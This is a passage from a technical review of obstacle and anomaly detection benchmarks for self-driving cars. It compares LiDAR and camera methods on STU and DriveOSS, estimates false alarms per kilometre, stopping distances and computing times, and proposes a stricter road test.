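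The next table gives AP and FPR95 in per cent, calculated over laser points. The STU test results come from Nekrasov and colleagues, the validation results from *ReinSeg* and the last column from Yan and colleagues. The first five rows use Mask4Former-3D. LIDO scores each point by how well its features fit those of the known classes, REL trains on artificial outliers, and ReinSeg adds camera images to LIDO.

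| Method | STU, hidden test | STU, validation | DriveOSS test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of three networks | 5.2 / 58.1 | 6.9 / 37.3 | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.1 / 82.4 | 0.2 / 79.8 | – |
| MaxLogit | 1.0 / 81.5 | 2.0 / 68.8 | 10.4 / 97.6 |
| Void classifier | 3.9 / 78.6 | 2.6 / 79.5 | – |
| RbA | 0.8 / 100 | 1.6 / 100 | 12.6 / 100 |
| LIDO | – | 27.5 / 34.9 | 4.4 / 32.7 |
| REL | – | 10.7 / 11.6 | – |
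| ReinSeg | – | 35.7 / 10.6 | – |

The methods ranked differently in the hidden STU test than on camera images. The ensemble, one of the weakest methods on RoadObstacle21, has the highest AP, while RbA, which reached about 90% on camera images, is below 1%. Nekrasov and colleagues found that single networks often gave unknown objects a known label with high confidence, for example "other vehicle" for a chair. They think disagreement between the three networks helped the ensemble. The Bayesian view had predicted this result for camera images.

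The low scores show that a method such as RbA cannot be expected to work on every mask-based network. Yan and colleagues found the same on DriveOSS, where the AUROC of RbA was 89.8% with one LiDAR network and 50.7%, about chance, with another. The low scores do not show that the camera methods would fail on new roads, because a few dozen laser points describe an object much less fully than a photograph does, and the networks and training data are also different.

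LIDO and ReinSeg are a large step forward, but their STU results come from the validation set, where four of the five earlier methods scored higher than on the hidden test. LIDO's AP was also only 4.4% on DriveOSS, although unknown objects seem to make up a larger share of the points there than in STU. Its FPR95 hardly changed, so LIDO still found the hardest points about as well but ranked many more normal points at the very top.

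Adding cameras helped most in familiar places. Yan and colleagues added camera images to two LiDAR networks on DriveOSS. In scenes without unknown objects, mean IoU on ordinary traffic rose by 2.1 points for one network and 13.5 for the other. In the test scenes from other places, it rose by 0.3 points for the first and fell by 2.7 for the second. ReinSeg gained from its cameras on STU, but its AP fell by only 0.7 points when it received images from a different scene of the same drive. Most of its lead over LIDO therefore doesn't depend on images of the actual scene.

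### A threshold fixed in advance

AP needs no threshold, but a car needs one to decide whether to brake, and scores can shift between roads. Suppose a threshold of 0.5 works well on dry asphalt, and every score rises by 0.2 on wet asphalt. The pixels keep the same order, so the AP for the wet road alone stays the same, but normal pixels that used to score between 0.3 and 0.5 now cause false alarms.

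By default, SegmentMeIfYouCan avoids this problem by using the test labels to choose the threshold, but a car does not have those labels. Chan and colleagues also based the minimum patch sizes on the labelled objects. They warn readers not to mistake the benchmark for a safety guarantee.

DriveOSS has a stricter procedure. For each method, Yan and colleagues chose the threshold that caught 95% of the unknown points in the validation recordings, then applied it unchanged to the test recordings. They labelled every point above the threshold "unknown" and left the others with their ordinary labels. LIDO had the best result, but its IoU for unknown objects was only 1.07%. If it also caught 95% of the unknown points in the test recordings, it wrongly labelled about 92 points "unknown" for each one it labelled correctly. Its mean IoU for the known classes fell from 41.0% to 23.0% because so many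 of their points had been labelled "unknown".

These figures show how many false alarms result when a detector must catch nearly everything, and a lower recall target would have produced fewer. ReinSeg has the same problem on STU, even when its threshold is chosen using the labels of the test scans. At 95% recall, it flags 20.6 million normal points in 1,960 scans, or about 10,500 per scan, to catch around 42 points on unknown objects. LIDO flags 67.5 million normal points. Nearly all of ReinSeg's false alarms lie on the road surface, where they are most harmful to a car's driving.

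### False alarms per kilometre

An engineer would want to know how often a car brakes for nothing per kilometre, rather than what share of pixels it gets wrong. The benchmark results allow a rough estimate. Entropy maximisation raised 158 false alarms on RoadObstacle21, or 0.48 per image. A car at 50 km/h takes 72 seconds to cover a kilometre, so at ten images a second it would analyse 720 images and raise about 350 false alarms.

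The true number of separate alarms would be lower, because the same crack or puddle appears in many successive images and the benchmark deliberately includes difficult roads. Newer methods also raise fewer false alarms. But even a hundredfold reduction would leave more than three per kilometre. A system that brakes on its own would need a rate many thousands of times lower than the estimate, and a few hundred images are too few to measure a rate that low.

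Tracking objects over time could remove many brief false alarms, but it could also remove real obstacles that the system detects only now and then. Suppose two systems each find a crate in 30 of 60 successive images. One finds it in every second image from the start, and the other only in the last 30, when the car is already close. Both have the same recall, but only the first gives the driver time to react. STU gives each object a number that stays the same throughout a sequence, which makes it possible to test for this difference. Its baseline methods, like those in DriveOSS, still analysed each scan separately.

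### Warning distance and computing time

A car at speed $v$ that needs a time $t$ to react and then brakes with deceleration $a$ comes to a stop after

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

With a reaction time of one second and firm braking on a dry road (7 m/s²), a car needs 28 m to stop from 50 km/h and 83 m from 100 km/h. An object's area in the image shrinks with the square of its distance, so a crate that covers 4,000 pixels at 28 m covers only about 450 at 83 m. In OoDIS, that would move the crate from the size group where UGainS has an object AP of 34.4% to the one where the AP is 8.5%. The weakness on small objects therefore matters mainly at high speed.

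A good result on the laser benchmark STU would be relevant to a car in a town but would leave motorway speeds untested. Nekrasov and colleagues labelled objects up to 150 m away but scored only those within 50 m, because most of their training data has no labels beyond that distance. They also left out objects with fewer than five laser points.

Computing time uses up part of the reaction time. Chan and colleagues timed the 2021 methods on a workstation graphics card. The middle column gives the seconds per image, and the last column gives the distance a car travels in that time at 50 km/h.

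| Method | Time per image | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy maximisation | 1.07 s | 15 m |
| Maximum softmax | 1.17 s | 16 m |
| Image resynthesis | 1.43 s | 20 m |
| SynBoost | 2.09 s | 29 m |
| Learned embedding density | 10.66 s | 148 m |
| ODIN | 16.74 s | 233 m |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 19.68 s | 273 m |
| Mahalanobis distance | 63.60 s | 883 m |

Speed has improved much more clearly than reliability. ReinSeg processes a laser scan and eight camera images in 45.9 ms on a recent desktop graphics card, during which the car moves 64 cm. On the same type of card, Yan and colleagues measured between 51 and 180 ms per frame for the DriveOSS methods. Computing the anomaly score took at most 0.25 ms of that, so the segmentation network takes up almost all the time. The slowest method, which combines LiDAR and cameras, was too slow for cameras that record ten images a second. A car's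 computer has less power and cooling than a desktop and must run other tasks at the same time.

### A test that could separate the two readings

The existing tests change the sensor, network, objects and roads all at once, so a lower score could have many causes. A better test would take the best camera systems exactly as published, compare them with softmax confidence on the same backbones, and fix all settings before anyone records the new images. A car would then drive towards single objects from 150 m away, covering all four combinations of familiar or new objects and familiar or new roads. "Familiar" would mean object classes that occur in COCO and road surfaces that occur in the public benchmarks. Some of the new roads should be outside Europe, and each combination should include night and rain.

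Each system would use a single threshold in all situations, set on separate recordings. The team would measure the distance from which a system reports the object continuously until the car reaches it. If the problem is nearly solved, this distance should be about the same in all four groups and longer than the stopping distance. If the high scores reflect fit to the benchmarks, the systems should do well with familiar objects on familiar roads and clearly worse in the other three groups. A drop only for new objects would suggest that the stand-ins are the cause, while a drop only on new roads would suggest the street images used in training.

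Every approach should count once, however many images it contains. A system would have to pass 299 independent approaches without a miss to show with 95% confidence that it detects at least 99% of such objects in time, since $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05. Measuring false alarms requires a separate drive on ordinary roads. If they occur at random at a rate of $\lambda$ per kilometre, the chance of none in $D$ kilometres is $e^{-\lambda D}$. A car would therefore have to drive about 3,000 km without a false alarm to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one per 1,000 km.

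The outcome could be mixed. The newer systems could keep a large lead over softmax confidence in all four groups and still detect small objects too late for a car travelling at 100 km/h to avoid hitting them.
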